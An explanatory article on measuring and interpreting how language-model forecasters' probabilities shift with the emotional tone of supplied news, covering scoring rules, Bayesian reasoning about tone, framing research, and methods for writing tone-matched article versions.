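# Sensitivity of language model forecasts to the emotional framing of supplied news

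## How language models forecast from news, and what emotional framing is

A language model forecaster is a language model, or a system built around one, that gives a probability for a specified future event, such as a 70 percent chance that a central bank cuts interest rates in March. Most such systems read news before they answer. The supplied news is the articles, headlines or summaries included in the model's input. The emotional framing of the news, or its tone, is the wording that conveys alarm, gloom, hope or enthusiasm about the stated facts without adding to them. A tone effect is any difference, beyond what chance would produce, between the probabilities a forecaster gives after reading two versions of an article that differ only in tone.

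### Questions, probabilities and scores

A forecasting question comes with a resolution criterion, the rule for settling it. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?", about SpaceX's large rocket. It would resolve Yes if Starship left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on April 30. Forecasters could read in a short background note that SpaceX had its launch licence and had called off an attempt because of a frozen valve. The question opened on April 17 and resolved Yes three days later.

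Metaculus, a forecasting website, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to apply a "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" is hard to settle this way. Whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 is much easier to settle. Metaculus also wants questions to have a neutral and objective tone, but no such rule applies to the news that a forecaster reads.

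The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the event certainly won't happen and 1 means it certainly will. One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 0.7 was good, since events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. So people judge forecasters over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events it puts at 70 percent should occur. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define calibration more generally as statistical consistency between the forecast distributions and the observations. They pair it with sharpness, which for a single probability means how close it is to 0 or 1. A weather service that announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but its forecasts aren't sharp enough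 to be of much use in planning a particular day.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes/no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. If the true chance of the event is p, the average score works out as

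p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is zero only when f equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting its honest estimate of p. If the true chance is 0.7, raising the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. By the same formula, if an article's tone shifts a correct forecast, the expected score worsens by the square of the shift.

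The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that gave forecasters no incentive to state something other than what they believed. Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern yes/no score. Scores from different publications may therefore need converting before they are compared. The paper also has an early calibration table, which groups 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and shows how often it rained in each group.

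A tester can measure a tone effect on the day a question opens, because this means comparing two forecasts with each other. Calibration and Brier scores can be calculated only once the outcome is known.

### From a question to a forecast

Forecasting from news is called "judgmental" because the forecaster weighs articles, reports and background knowledge, whereas statistical forecasting fits a model to tables of numbers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value. Comparable sales are easy to include in a statistical model, but a news article claiming that a nearby building has begun to tilt is hard to include, even though any reader can tell whether it would raise or lower the price.

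The usual system has five steps: search, rate, summarize, forecast and combine. A language model first turns the question into search queries. Halawi and colleagues also have it split the question into parts, so that a search about an election covers campaign finances and the economy as well as the polls. News search services return articles published before the forecast date. A model then rates each article's relevance, using the title and first 250 words in Halawi and colleagues' system, and the system drops articles with low ratings. A model summarizes the rest, focusing on what is relevant to the question. One or more models then read the question, its resolution criterion and the summaries, reason in writing, and give a probability, repeating this several times. The system combines these probabilities into one. Halawi and colleagues use a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of outliers.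 Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, follow the same steps but use a median, and regard this design as representative of the systems in use.

Forecasting bots differ in how they gather news and combine forecasts. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in recent tournaments. The organizers' starter template fetches articles through a news search service called AskNews, tells the model to act as a "professional forecaster", and takes the mean or median of several forecasts. Several of the builders had switched to agents, which are models that choose what to look up next. The system of Alur and colleagues, which forecasts about as well as skilled people, runs several agents independently. A supervising model then does further searches where the agents disagree, and a statistical correction moves the final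 probability away from 0.5, because the models' probabilities tend to be too close to it. In all of these designs, a journalist's wording can reach the forecasting model, either directly or through another model's summary.

### Two kinds of framing, and tone between them

Framing is how a text presents its subject. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) divides framing research into two traditions.

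Equivalence framing presents the same information in different words. In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), people chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group saw the same programs described by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most of the first group chose the certain option, while most of the second group chose the gamble. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) applies the idea to language models by wording the same probabilities as gains or losses. It examines the advice models give,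 whereas a forecasting test would examine the probability itself.

Emphasis framing changes which parts of a subject stand out. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. A text can do this through placement, repetition or omission. In Brugman's example, one report on homelessness focuses on children who lose a safe home, and another focuses on the cost of emergency shelters. Both can be accurate, but they give the reader different information, and a forecaster that gives different probabilities after reading them may simply be responding to that difference.

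Emotional framing falls between equivalence and emphasis framing. As in equivalence framing, the stated facts stay the same, but arithmetic cannot turn "prices fell 4 percent" into "prices plunged 4 percent". "Plunged" adds the judgment that 4 percent is a lot and, like an emphasis frame, makes the fall more salient. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that headlines mix the two kinds through how they present numbers, which verbs and emotional terms they use, and which denominators they omit.

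Even strictly equivalent statements can convey different information. Brugman notes that a speaker who says two-thirds of voters support a policy, when they could have said one-third oppose it, reveals something about their own view. Tone can do the same and may sometimes carry real information, so an effect of tone on a forecast is not necessarily a mistake.

### One news item in three tones

Suppose the question is whether a new bridge in the town of Halden will open to traffic before July 1. The town, the bridge and the news about them are invented.

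| Tone | Supplied news |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Inspectors on Monday found cracks in 3 of the 40 steel joints of the new Halden bridge. Repairs will take two weeks. The contractor has kept the planned opening date of June 20. |
| Alarmed | Grim news from the new Halden bridge: inspectors on Monday found cracks in no fewer than 3 of its 40 steel joints. Repairs will take two long weeks. The planned opening date of June 20, which the contractor has kept, looms. |
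| Hopeful | Cheering news from the new Halden bridge: inspectors on Monday found cracks in just 3 of its 40 steel joints. Repairs will take a mere two weeks. The planned opening date of June 20, which the contractor has kept, beckons. |

The three versions are tone-matched, meaning they give the same day, number of joints, repair time and opening date in the same order. If a forecaster consistently answered 0.80 to the hopeful version and 0.70 to the alarmed one across repeated runs, the tone effect would be 10 percentage points.

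A single word can give one version information that the other lacks. If the alarmed version had said that the contractor was "clinging" to June 20, it would have suggested that the date was unrealistic, and a sensible forecaster should react to that. A strict reader might object even to "no fewer than 3" and "just 3", since each suggests how many cracks the writer had expected.

*Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model* (2024) is a precedent for rewriting whole articles in this way. It used ChatGPT to produce angry, fearful and hopeful versions of *Washington Post* economic stories and compared them with a neutral version by a human journalist. It studied the emotions and trust of human readers, so it provides a method but no evidence about forecasts. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) instead keeps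 the company's figures fixed and puts the tone in a separate commentary, which is marked as opinion and adds no facts. This makes it much easier to be sure that the facts have not changed, but it is less realistic, because news articles seldom confine their tone to a separate, labelled section.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Many studies of language models have "tone" or "framing" in their titles, but they often change quite different things. Four of these changes matter for forecasting, and the bridge example can illustrate each.

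- The tone of the article. The forecaster reads the alarmed or the hopeful version, and the question and the instructions stay the same.
- The tone of the instruction. The article is neutral, but the user writes "Could you kindly estimate" in one run and something insulting in the next. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) works this way, with five levels of politeness from very polite to very rude, and it counts correct answers to test questions.
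- The wording of the question. "Will the bridge open before July 1?" becomes "The bridge is bound to be late, so will it really open before July 1?" *FramingQA* (2026) covers this ground: its authors slant the question, put a slanted premise in front of a neutral question, or do both, while the underlying facts stay fixed.
- The facts. The article now reports cracks in 12 joints, which may be true or may be somebody's invention. Lu and Zhang measure how forecast probabilities respond to fabricated news.

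A tone effect, as defined above, concerns only the first of these, the tone of the article. The other three serve as comparisons. A model that gives worse answers to rude users may be unaffected by a gloomy tone in the news, and the reverse is just as possible. Changed facts are the most useful comparison, because a forecaster *should* change its forecast when 3 cracked joints become 12. The size of that change, the fact effect, helps us judge whether a tone effect is large. It also helps identify forecasters that ignore the news altogether, which would otherwise appear robust to tone.

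### Why an outlet's style matters

If a forecaster is sensitive to tone, its probabilities depend partly on which outlet's account of an event its search returns. Outlets do differ in how they frame news. Zhou and Zhang graded 63,926 Chinese headlines from 2026 on a five-level scale of framing strength. The top two levels, which cover suspense, threat, and headlines that manipulate the reader in several ways at once, accounted for 17.2 percent of headlines at Jingchu Net, 10.1 percent at China News Service and 6.8 percent at Xinhua. Some of that gap may come from what each outlet covers, since 25.2 percent of health headlines reached those levels, compared with 7.3 percent of finance headlines. The scale also measures more than emotion. Still, an outlet that favors alarming headlines could shift a tone-sensitive forecaster's probabilities without publishing anything false.

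Bot builders already worry about a related problem, biased sources. One told Dhawka and colleagues that the bot gave too much weight to heavily biased sources, and many builders query several sources to get a broader picture. Using several sources should help when one outlet is gloomier than the rest, but it will help much less after a bank failure or a disease outbreak, when most of the press may sound alarmed at once.

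## How far tone should move a forecast

If alarmed articles come before bad outcomes more often than calm articles with the same facts do, a good forecaster should give a bad outcome a higher probability after reading an alarmed one. A tester therefore needs to know how far tone should move a forecast before counting any movement as an error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the movement should be.

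### Bayes' rule applied to tone

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. For tone, the rule is

odds given facts and tone = odds given facts × P(tone | event, facts) / P(tone | no event, facts).

The upright bar means "given". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often writers adopt this tone when the event is going to happen with how often they adopt it when the event isn't, given the same reported facts. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and tone should not change the forecast.

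Suppose the facts alone give a probability of 0.30 that the Halden bridge will miss its July 1 deadline. Suppose also that, with facts like these, alarmed coverage appears before 60 percent of late openings and 40 percent of punctual ones. Alarmed coverage then multiplies the odds of a late opening by 1.5, from 0.43 to 0.64, so the forecast should rise to about 0.39. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such bridges, 300 open late, 180 of them after alarmed coverage, and 700 open on time, 280 of them after alarmed coverage. So 180 of the 460 bridges with alarmed coverage open late, which is 39 percent.

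The other 540 bridges had calm coverage, and 120 of them, or 22 percent, opened late, so calm coverage is also evidence. A forecaster that follows the rule exactly will answer 0.39 after an alarmed article and 0.22 after a calm one, and none of that 17-percentage-point gap is error.

The same ratio raises a forecast of 0.05 to 0.07 and a forecast of 0.50 to 0.60. In log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the shift is always ln 1.5, or 0.41.

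The numerator and denominator of the fraction both hold the reported facts fixed. Suppose half of all bridge stories report serious faults, and 60 percent of those bridges open late. The other half report minor faults, and 20 percent of those bridges open late. Writers sound alarmed about 80 percent of the serious faults and 20 percent of the minor ones, and they know nothing beyond what they print. Across all the stories, alarm comes before 65 percent of late openings and 40 percent of punctual ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Within each group of stories, the ratio is 1. A forecaster that has already adjusted for the faults and then multiplies its odds by 1.6 because the story sounds alarmed is counting the faults twice.

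Five independent alarmed articles, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would justify moving a forecast from 0.30 to 0.76. Five articles that reword the same agency report would justify little more movement than one of them.

### What a writer's tone can give away

One reason the ratio might differ from 1 is that the writer knows something and lets it show. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, psychologists commonly take framing effects as evidence that human decisions are incoherent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this conclusion is justified only if the descriptions are "information equivalent" as well as logically equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker picked.

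People rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75 percent lean" than when it is labeled "25 percent fat." The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. On the leakage account, a speaker who says "75 percent lean" implies that most ground beef is less lean, and a listener who draws that inference is using real evidence about how speakers talk.

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether framing effects come from such inferences. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys had done equally well on standardized math tests. One version said that girls do just as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard. The other version reversed the order. Participants then chose which sex was naturally better at math. Among those who did not name these sentences as an influence, 77 percent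 chose boys after the first version and 35 percent after the second. People who scored higher on a separate test of reading implied meaning were more likely to choose the group that the wording favored.

The experiment varied sentence structure rather than emotional tone, and it measured a choice between two groups rather than a probability forecast. Still, it suggests that a better reader may be *more* sensitive to framing. It also suggests a reason for caution, because the report described equal scores and so did not support the implied message. The effect was smaller among readers who did name the sentences as an influence, of whom 51 percent chose boys after one version and 29 percent after the other. In a second experiment, readers who named the sentences showed a smaller effect only when there was a math stereotype about the groups. Readers seem to have discounted the hint when they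 had a reason to distrust it.

The same two-stage reading applies to news tone. A reporter who has talked to the engineers off the record might write that June 20 "looms" without printing the reason, and the word is then weak evidence, like hearsay. If an editor adds "looms" to attract readers, the word is not evidence about the bridge. If an outlet sounds alarmed about everything, both probabilities in the fraction are close to 1, and so is their ratio.

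Tone can also predict an event by helping to cause it. Alarmed coverage of a bank may lead customers to withdraw their money, even if the journalists know nothing beyond what they printed. This effect is irrelevant to questions whose outcome doesn't depend on how people react to the news, such as whether a steel joint will crack.

### Whether media tone predicts outcomes

Much of the evidence comes from finance, where prices provide a daily record of outcomes. Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, measured the tone of "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column about the previous day's trading, from 1984 to 1999. A program counted the column's words in 77 categories from a psychological dictionary. Tetlock combined the counts into a single "pessimism" score, which rose mainly with words for negative outlook, weakness, failure and falling. He then tested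 whether pessimism predicted the Dow Jones index over the next five trading days, controlling for recent returns, trading volume and volatility.

When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow's return the next day was 0.081 percentage points lower. The index recovered 0.068 percentage points over the rest of the trading week, and the difference between the fall and the recovery was too small to distinguish from zero. Tetlock argues that the fall would have lasted if the column's pessimism had contained new information about what companies were worth, and that there would have been no fall if it had contained only information already in the price. A dip that soon reverses is what one would expect if pessimistic investors sell and others then buy at the lower prices.

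The right ratio therefore depends on the question. Suppose that daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent, a round figure for illustration. Tetlock's result then raises the chance that the Dow falls tomorrow from about 48 percent to 51 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.14. The ratio is close to 1 if the question is whether the Dow will be lower in a week. Lachana and Schröder (2025) found a similarly short-lived relation between returns and the sentiment of market articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment website. Both ratios may overstate the effect of tone, since a word count cannot separate a gloomy adjective from a plain report that prices fell.

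Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, separated articles by tone more directly. Economists track uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles that discuss it. Hartley trained a language model to find such articles in old American newspapers, used a second model to label them negative, neutral or positive, and compared monthly changes in each group with stock returns from 1900 to 1950. Under the two looser definitions of a relevant article, when the negative index rose 10 percent, the monthly return was about 0.3 percentage points lower. Returns did not change with the neutral index.

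This is limited evidence for the effect of tone because it compares coverage with returns in the same month, and journalists may have sounded alarmed because prices had already fallen. A forecaster needs the link with the *following* month, which is similar for negative and neutral articles. Hartley's coefficients are 0.025 and 0.023 for negative coverage under the two definitions and 0.028 under both for neutral coverage, so more coverage of either kind came before slightly higher returns. The articles also differed in subject. When Hartley tightened the definition to admit only the clearest cases of economic policy uncertainty, military and foreign affairs terms in the negative articles fell by more than half, and the same-month link disappeared.

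The case for letting tone move a forecast is somewhat stronger for the wider economy. In *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues (2026) scored the sentiment of more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles published between 1977 and 2024. Adding the scores improved forecasts of GDP growth and inflation for periods outside the data used to fit the model. They also found that media sentiment shifts household expectations of inflation and wages, which is one way for tone to affect the economy itself. But their theoretical model divides press sentiment into momentum from earlier coverage, the state of the economy, the central bank's announcements, and an editorial remainder. Only the remainder corresponds to tone as a tester would vary it, and the scores that improved the forecasts combine all four.

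Any ratio estimated from the past may also change. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, note that strong hiring figures can raise share prices when inflation is falling and lower them when investors fear higher interest rates. They also describe an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the market. Their bets were right 51.5 percent of the time, and about 45 percent of the players lost money. If seeing the next day's news helps a trader so little, the emotional wording of today's news is unlikely to help much.

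These studies point to small ratios for stock prices. Stocks are a hard test because traders read the same news, and prices quickly come to reflect any signal in it. A local reporter's tone could be more informative about something nobody trades on, such as the opening date of a town bridge. None of these studies matched articles on their stated facts and then checked whether tone predicted a yes/no event, as the formula requires.

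### Emotion that moves estimates without evidence

People's estimates respond to emotion even when it comes with no relevant evidence. *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981) summarized three experiments, which Johnson and Tversky reported in full in 1983. Participants read a newspaper-style account of one person's death, supposedly for a study of news reporting. The graphic stories left them much more depressed than a control group, but contained almost no information about how common any cause of death was. Participants then estimated how many people die from various causes, in what looked like a separate questionnaire.

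Readers of the stories gave frequency estimates about 40 percent higher than the control group's for all the causes of death. The rise was no larger for causes that resembled the one in the story. In the third experiment, an unhappy story with no death or danger in it had almost the same effect, and the effect extended to estimates of divorce and bankruptcy. For a rare event, raising the frequency by 40 percent is nearly the same as multiplying the odds by 1.4, whereas the stories justified multiplying them by about 1, which means leaving them unchanged.

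Testers can use this result as a check. If a gloomy article about a bridge also makes a model more pessimistic about an unrelated election or a distant company, the writer's private knowledge of the bridge can't explain that shift.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a national experiment on 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, conducted in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to anger, fear or sadness, using a procedure described in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003). Participants wrote about what made them feel that emotion most, then saw a picture and heard an audio clip chosen to strengthen it. The anger clip was about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, the fear clip was about the threat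 of anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness clip was about a pregnant widow. Participants then gave the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, of eight events in the next 12 months, five related to terrorism and three ordinary risks such as catching flu.

Fear raised the risk estimates and anger lowered them, but the estimates were high regardless. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that participants put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20 percent on average, and the average American's at 48 percent. In a representative sample, the two averages should be about the same.

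The clips differed in information as well as tone. A warning about anthrax tells viewers about terrorism, while a street celebration gives a different kind of information. Random assignment therefore shows that the clips and writing tasks changed the estimates, but not that emotion alone did. Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern with emotions people already felt, which supports a role for emotion, although more fearful people may differ in other ways too. Johnson and Tversky's stories are cleaner evidence that mood alone is enough to change estimates.

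The fact that fear and anger have opposite effects matters more to a tester than the size of those effects. A test that groups fearful and angry articles together as "negative" could show no average effect because the two cancel out. Language models also learn from text written by people whose estimates move in these ways, so a model might learn both a sensible response to tone and people's overreaction to it.

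### When the tester assigns the tone at random

If a tester writes an alarmed and a calm version of the same article and picks one at random for the model to read, the tone gives no evidence about the event being forecast. But the model has no information about the random choice, so a forecast that shifts with the tone may reflect a rule that works well on real news.

In the example of the 1,000 bridges, a forecaster that ignores tone and always answers 0.30 gets an expected Brier score of 0.210. If it uses tone correctly, answering 0.39 or 0.22, its expected score improves to 0.203. But in an experiment that assigns each tone half the time, the same answers worsen its expected score to 0.217. The tester would record a tone effect of 17 points and might remove it, making the forecaster less accurate in real use.

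One answer is to tell the model that the tone is uninformative, for example by explaining that a coin toss decided the wording. The correct ratio is then 1, and any consistent tone effect that remains is an error. The explanation needs to be precise, because models in Khaybullina's experiment were told that the commentary held no facts, but a gloomy opinion without facts may still come from someone who knows something.

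The drawback is that forecasters in ordinary use receive no such notice. A model that ignores tone when told to may follow it the rest of the time, and the notice may draw the model's attention to wording it would have passed over. It helps to run the test both with and without the notice. The part of the effect that remains with the notice is an error. The part that the notice removes could be a sensible inference or a bias that the instruction suppresses, and this experiment doesn't show which.

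The other answer is to estimate from archives how informative tone really is, and to count only the excess as error:

1. Collect questions whose outcomes are known, each with an article published before the forecast date.
2. Remove the emotional wording from each article and have the forecaster give a probability from what is left.
3. Have people who don't know the outcome label the original article as alarmed or calm.
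4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log odds in step 2 and the tone label. The coefficient on the label estimates how far apart the forecasts for alarmed and calm articles should be, in log odds.

In the bridge example this coefficient would be 0.81, so the odds should be 2.25 times as high after alarmed coverage as after calm coverage. A forecaster that answers 0.45 after alarmed articles and 0.20 after calm ones raises the odds by a factor of about 3.3, so it overreacts by a factor of nearly 1.5. One that answers 0.32 and 0.28 raises them by a factor of only 1.2, so it makes too little use of the evidence in the tone. If an experiment counted every tone effect as an error, the second forecaster would score better than one with the correct factor of 2.25.

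This works only with a large archive. With 1,000 bridges, the 95 percent confidence interval around 2.25 would run from about 1.7 to 3.0. With 100, it would run from 0.9 to 5.4, which includes the possibility that tone has no predictive value. If step 2 removes a relevant fact along with the adjectives, the regression will attribute that fact's predictive value to tone, and too much of the effect will appear justified. The estimate applies only to the outlets, subjects and years in the archive.

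The random-wording notice is easy to add, so every test should include it. Where no suitable archive exists, a tester can still work out how informative tone would have to be to justify the observed effect. The forecaster that answered 0.80 to the hopeful Halden article and 0.70 to the alarmed one gave odds of 4 and 2.33, which differ by a factor of 1.7. To justify that, the ratio of hopeful to alarmed articles would have to be 1.7 times as high before punctual openings as before late ones, among articles reporting the same facts. On the bell-curve assumption used above, two of Tetlock's columns two standard deviations apart in pessimism would justify a factor of only about 1.3 for the next day's market. Tone could be more informative about bridges than about stocks, but a tester who can't think of a reason why reporters would know that much more than they print should treat most of the 1.7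 as error.

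## Writing versions of an article that differ only in tone

The factor of 1.7 in the Halden example is a tone effect only if the hopeful and alarmed articles report the same facts. If the hopeful version also drops a warning from the engineers, the tester has accidentally measured the effect of a missing fact. So most of the work in a tone test goes into writing the articles.

### From one article to three versions

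The first step is to list the article's facts. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, edited 60 English news articles to between 180 and 260 words and broke each into 6 to 10 separate facts. For a forecasting test, each entry should record what happened, any number or date, who said so, and how sure they were. The Halden article yields four entries: inspectors found cracks on Monday, the cracks are in 3 of 40 joints, repairs will take two weeks, and the contractor has kept June 20. The article states the repair time as certain and gives no source. A rewriter can easily change that entry by adding "officials fear" or "the contractor promises", since either phrase supplies a source.

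The rewriter, whether a person or a language model, then gets the article and the list and writes neutral, hopeful and alarmed versions. *MANTIS* (2026), which introduces a set of rewritten news articles for testing fake-news detectors, includes an instruction worth copying. The model must keep the main actors and all important numbers, dates, negations, causal relations, expressions of uncertainty and sources, copy direct quotations word for word, and add no implication or degree of certainty. For a neutral version, the model removes alarmist or celebratory wording from the journalist's narration only. For an emotional version, it strengthens whichever emotion suits the event. That part of the instruction doesn't suit a forecasting test, which needs both a hopeful and an alarmed version of the same event.

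The prompts in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) let the tester choose the emotion. The wording must convey that emotion clearly enough for a separate emotion classifier to recognize it, but may not name it. This restriction is useful for news articles because a phrase like "fears are growing" adds the factual claim that somebody is afraid.

Adding tone to a neutral text is safer than asking a model to remove it from a loaded one. Liu planted known changes of wording, grammar or order in the 60 articles and asked three models to produce minimally slanted versions. The models undid only 4 to 7 percent of the changes. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it undid just 7 percent. This is also a problem for the archive method of estimating how informative tone is, because any tone left in the stripped articles adds part of its predictive value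 to the supposedly tone-free forecast.

The next step is to check the new version against the list. In a strict check, someone who sees only the new version fills in a blank list from it, and the version fails if there is any difference from the original list. *MANTIS* reports a quicker check, in which two annotators compared 60 rewrites with their originals. After discussion, they agreed that 58 kept the factual claims, 57 showed the intended change of presentation, and 56 did both. A language model that answered yes or no on whether the facts matched agreed with the annotators fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model judge is useful for a first pass over thousands of articles, but if there are only fifty, people should read them all.

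Researchers also need to check that the tone changed, because a forecaster can look robust simply because the "alarmed" articles aren't alarming. People or a separate model can rate each version from very gloomy to very hopeful without knowing which tone the writer intended. The hopeful and alarmed versions should be about equally far from the neutral one. The raters should also name the emotion, since fear and anger can move risk estimates in opposite directions.

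Finally, the versions should match in length and in the order of their facts. The invented Halden articles only partly do so, since the alarmed version has 41 words, the hopeful one 40 and the neutral one 33. The alarmed and hopeful forecasts are therefore comparable, but the extra words could explain part of either one's difference from the neutral forecast. Opening the neutral version with "The latest news from the new Halden bridge" would close most of the gap in length. The order should stay fixed because moving a fact to the top makes it more prominent, which Liu treats as a separate kind of framing.

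### A comment, a few words or a whole rewrite

The tester can add tone in three ways. The simplest is to leave the article unchanged and attach a comment, as Khaybullina did with six pairs of upbeat and gloomy commentaries. This keeps the facts fixed, but a forecaster might sensibly disregard a labeled opinion and still react to "plunged" in a headline. A null result with comments is therefore weak evidence that tone in ordinary news has no effect.

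Editing single words changes an article's tone the way journalists do. Liu made two, four or six changes of evaluative wording per article, kept the order of sentences and paragraphs, and recorded every change. Readers can check six logged edits in a minute, and comparing the three levels of editing would show whether the forecast moves further as the wording gets stronger. However, changing a few adjectives may have no measurable effect, and even one word can convey a fact, as "clinging" to June 20 would.

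Having a language model rewrite the whole article gives the most natural text and takes the least effort, but it changes hundreds of words at once, so there is much more to check. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes this approach for chief executives' presentations to investors, with prompts that tell the model to preserve the financial figures and vary the qualitative language. This protects only some of the facts, because qualitative language can also contain important news, such as a statement that a major customer is leaving.

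For most tests, word edits are the best main method, and testers can use whole rewrites to check that the result holds in more natural text. If a forecaster responds to the rewrites but not to the word edits, testers should check the rewrites for changed facts before attributing the difference to stronger tone.

### Whole rewrites and fake-news detectors

Researchers who study fake news have tried rewriting whole articles on a fairly large scale. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model write positive, negative and neutral versions of political and celebrity news. They told the model which sentiment to use and instructed it not to change any facts or to summarize or expand the article. They then tested the versions on detectors, which are models that label an article real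 or fake.

In one experiment, researchers gave the real articles a negative tone and the fake ones a positive tone, expecting this to mislead the detectors. They scored the results with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to real and fake articles. On the political news, the score fell from 81.3 to 59.8 for RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task, and from 72.7 to 67.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with no special training.

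Another experiment put all 90 political test articles into one tone at a time, either neutral, positive or negative. Of the 22 fake articles that Llama had correctly labeled fake in their original wording, it labeled 10 as real when they were neutral, 4 when they were positive and 2 when they were negative. It also labeled 5 real articles as fake when they were neutral, compared with 12 or 13 in the other two tones. Llama apparently treated a neutral tone as a sign that an article was real.

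One expert checked the facts in 30 of the rewrites, ten in each tone. All ten neutral versions passed. Seven of the negative versions passed, the fewest of any tone, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. Ten articles is a small sample. If a quarter of all neutral rewrites contained a changed fact, ten picked at random would still all pass about 6 percent of the time. Llama, used as a fact judge, agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.66, which is weaker agreement than the judge in *MANTIS* had with its annotators.

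Changed facts may therefore explain part of the negative versions' effect on the detectors. They are less likely to explain the neutral versions' effect, since those versions passed the check. Tahmasebi and colleagues also put the neutral versions through a second neutral rewrite, and Llama's score changed by no more than 2 points, so another round of rewriting made little difference by itself. All of these results concern verdicts on whether an article is fake, for which tone may be relevant evidence. They show that tone can change a model's judgment, but not how much it would change the probability a model assigns to a future event.

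Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, used a looser prompt, instructing GPT-4o to rewrite each article "using" a given emotion without mentioning facts. They inspected some of the rewrites and found that the major claims were "generally preserved". On the political articles, the accuracy of four detectors fell by 13 to 17 percentage points when the rewrites expressed joy or happiness, but the inspection was too limited to show how much of that drop came from tone. Although the two emotions are nearly synonymous, a detector's accuracy on the joyful and happy versions differed by as much as 4 points. Differences of that size may come from the particular rewrite rather than the emotion.

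### Rewriting rules from financial news

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give much more detailed rules in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*. They altered real financial news to test whether models notice misinformation. One of their four kinds of alteration, "sentiment amplification", strengthens an article's tone without changing its facts. They used it only on articles that mentioned a business measure such as revenue, contained mild or hedged language, and weren't already dramatic.

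GPT-4.1 rewrote the articles. It was not allowed to change numbers, dates, companies, events or outcomes, or to add causes, reactions or predictions. Each rewrite had to be between 0.9 and 1.3 times as long as the original. FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text, checked that good news had not become bad news or the reverse.

Human annotators then passed or failed each rewrite. They failed any rewrite that changed or added a fact, including a new company, deal or crisis. They could accept "remarkable" and "decisive", but not "explosive", "devastating" or "fever pitch". They also had to reject invented investor anxiety, which is easy to introduce when making an article gloomier. They could accept a slightly firmer hedge as long as it did not become a dramatic prediction.

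Tone was still the hardest thing to change cleanly. In a spot check after a full expert review, a second expert passed 38 of 47 sentiment rewrites (81 percent). The expert passed at least 93 percent of each of the other three kinds, which reversed the direction of the news, changed its numbers or replaced its causes. Two annotators agreed on 85 percent of the sentiment rewrites and on about 96 percent or more of the others.

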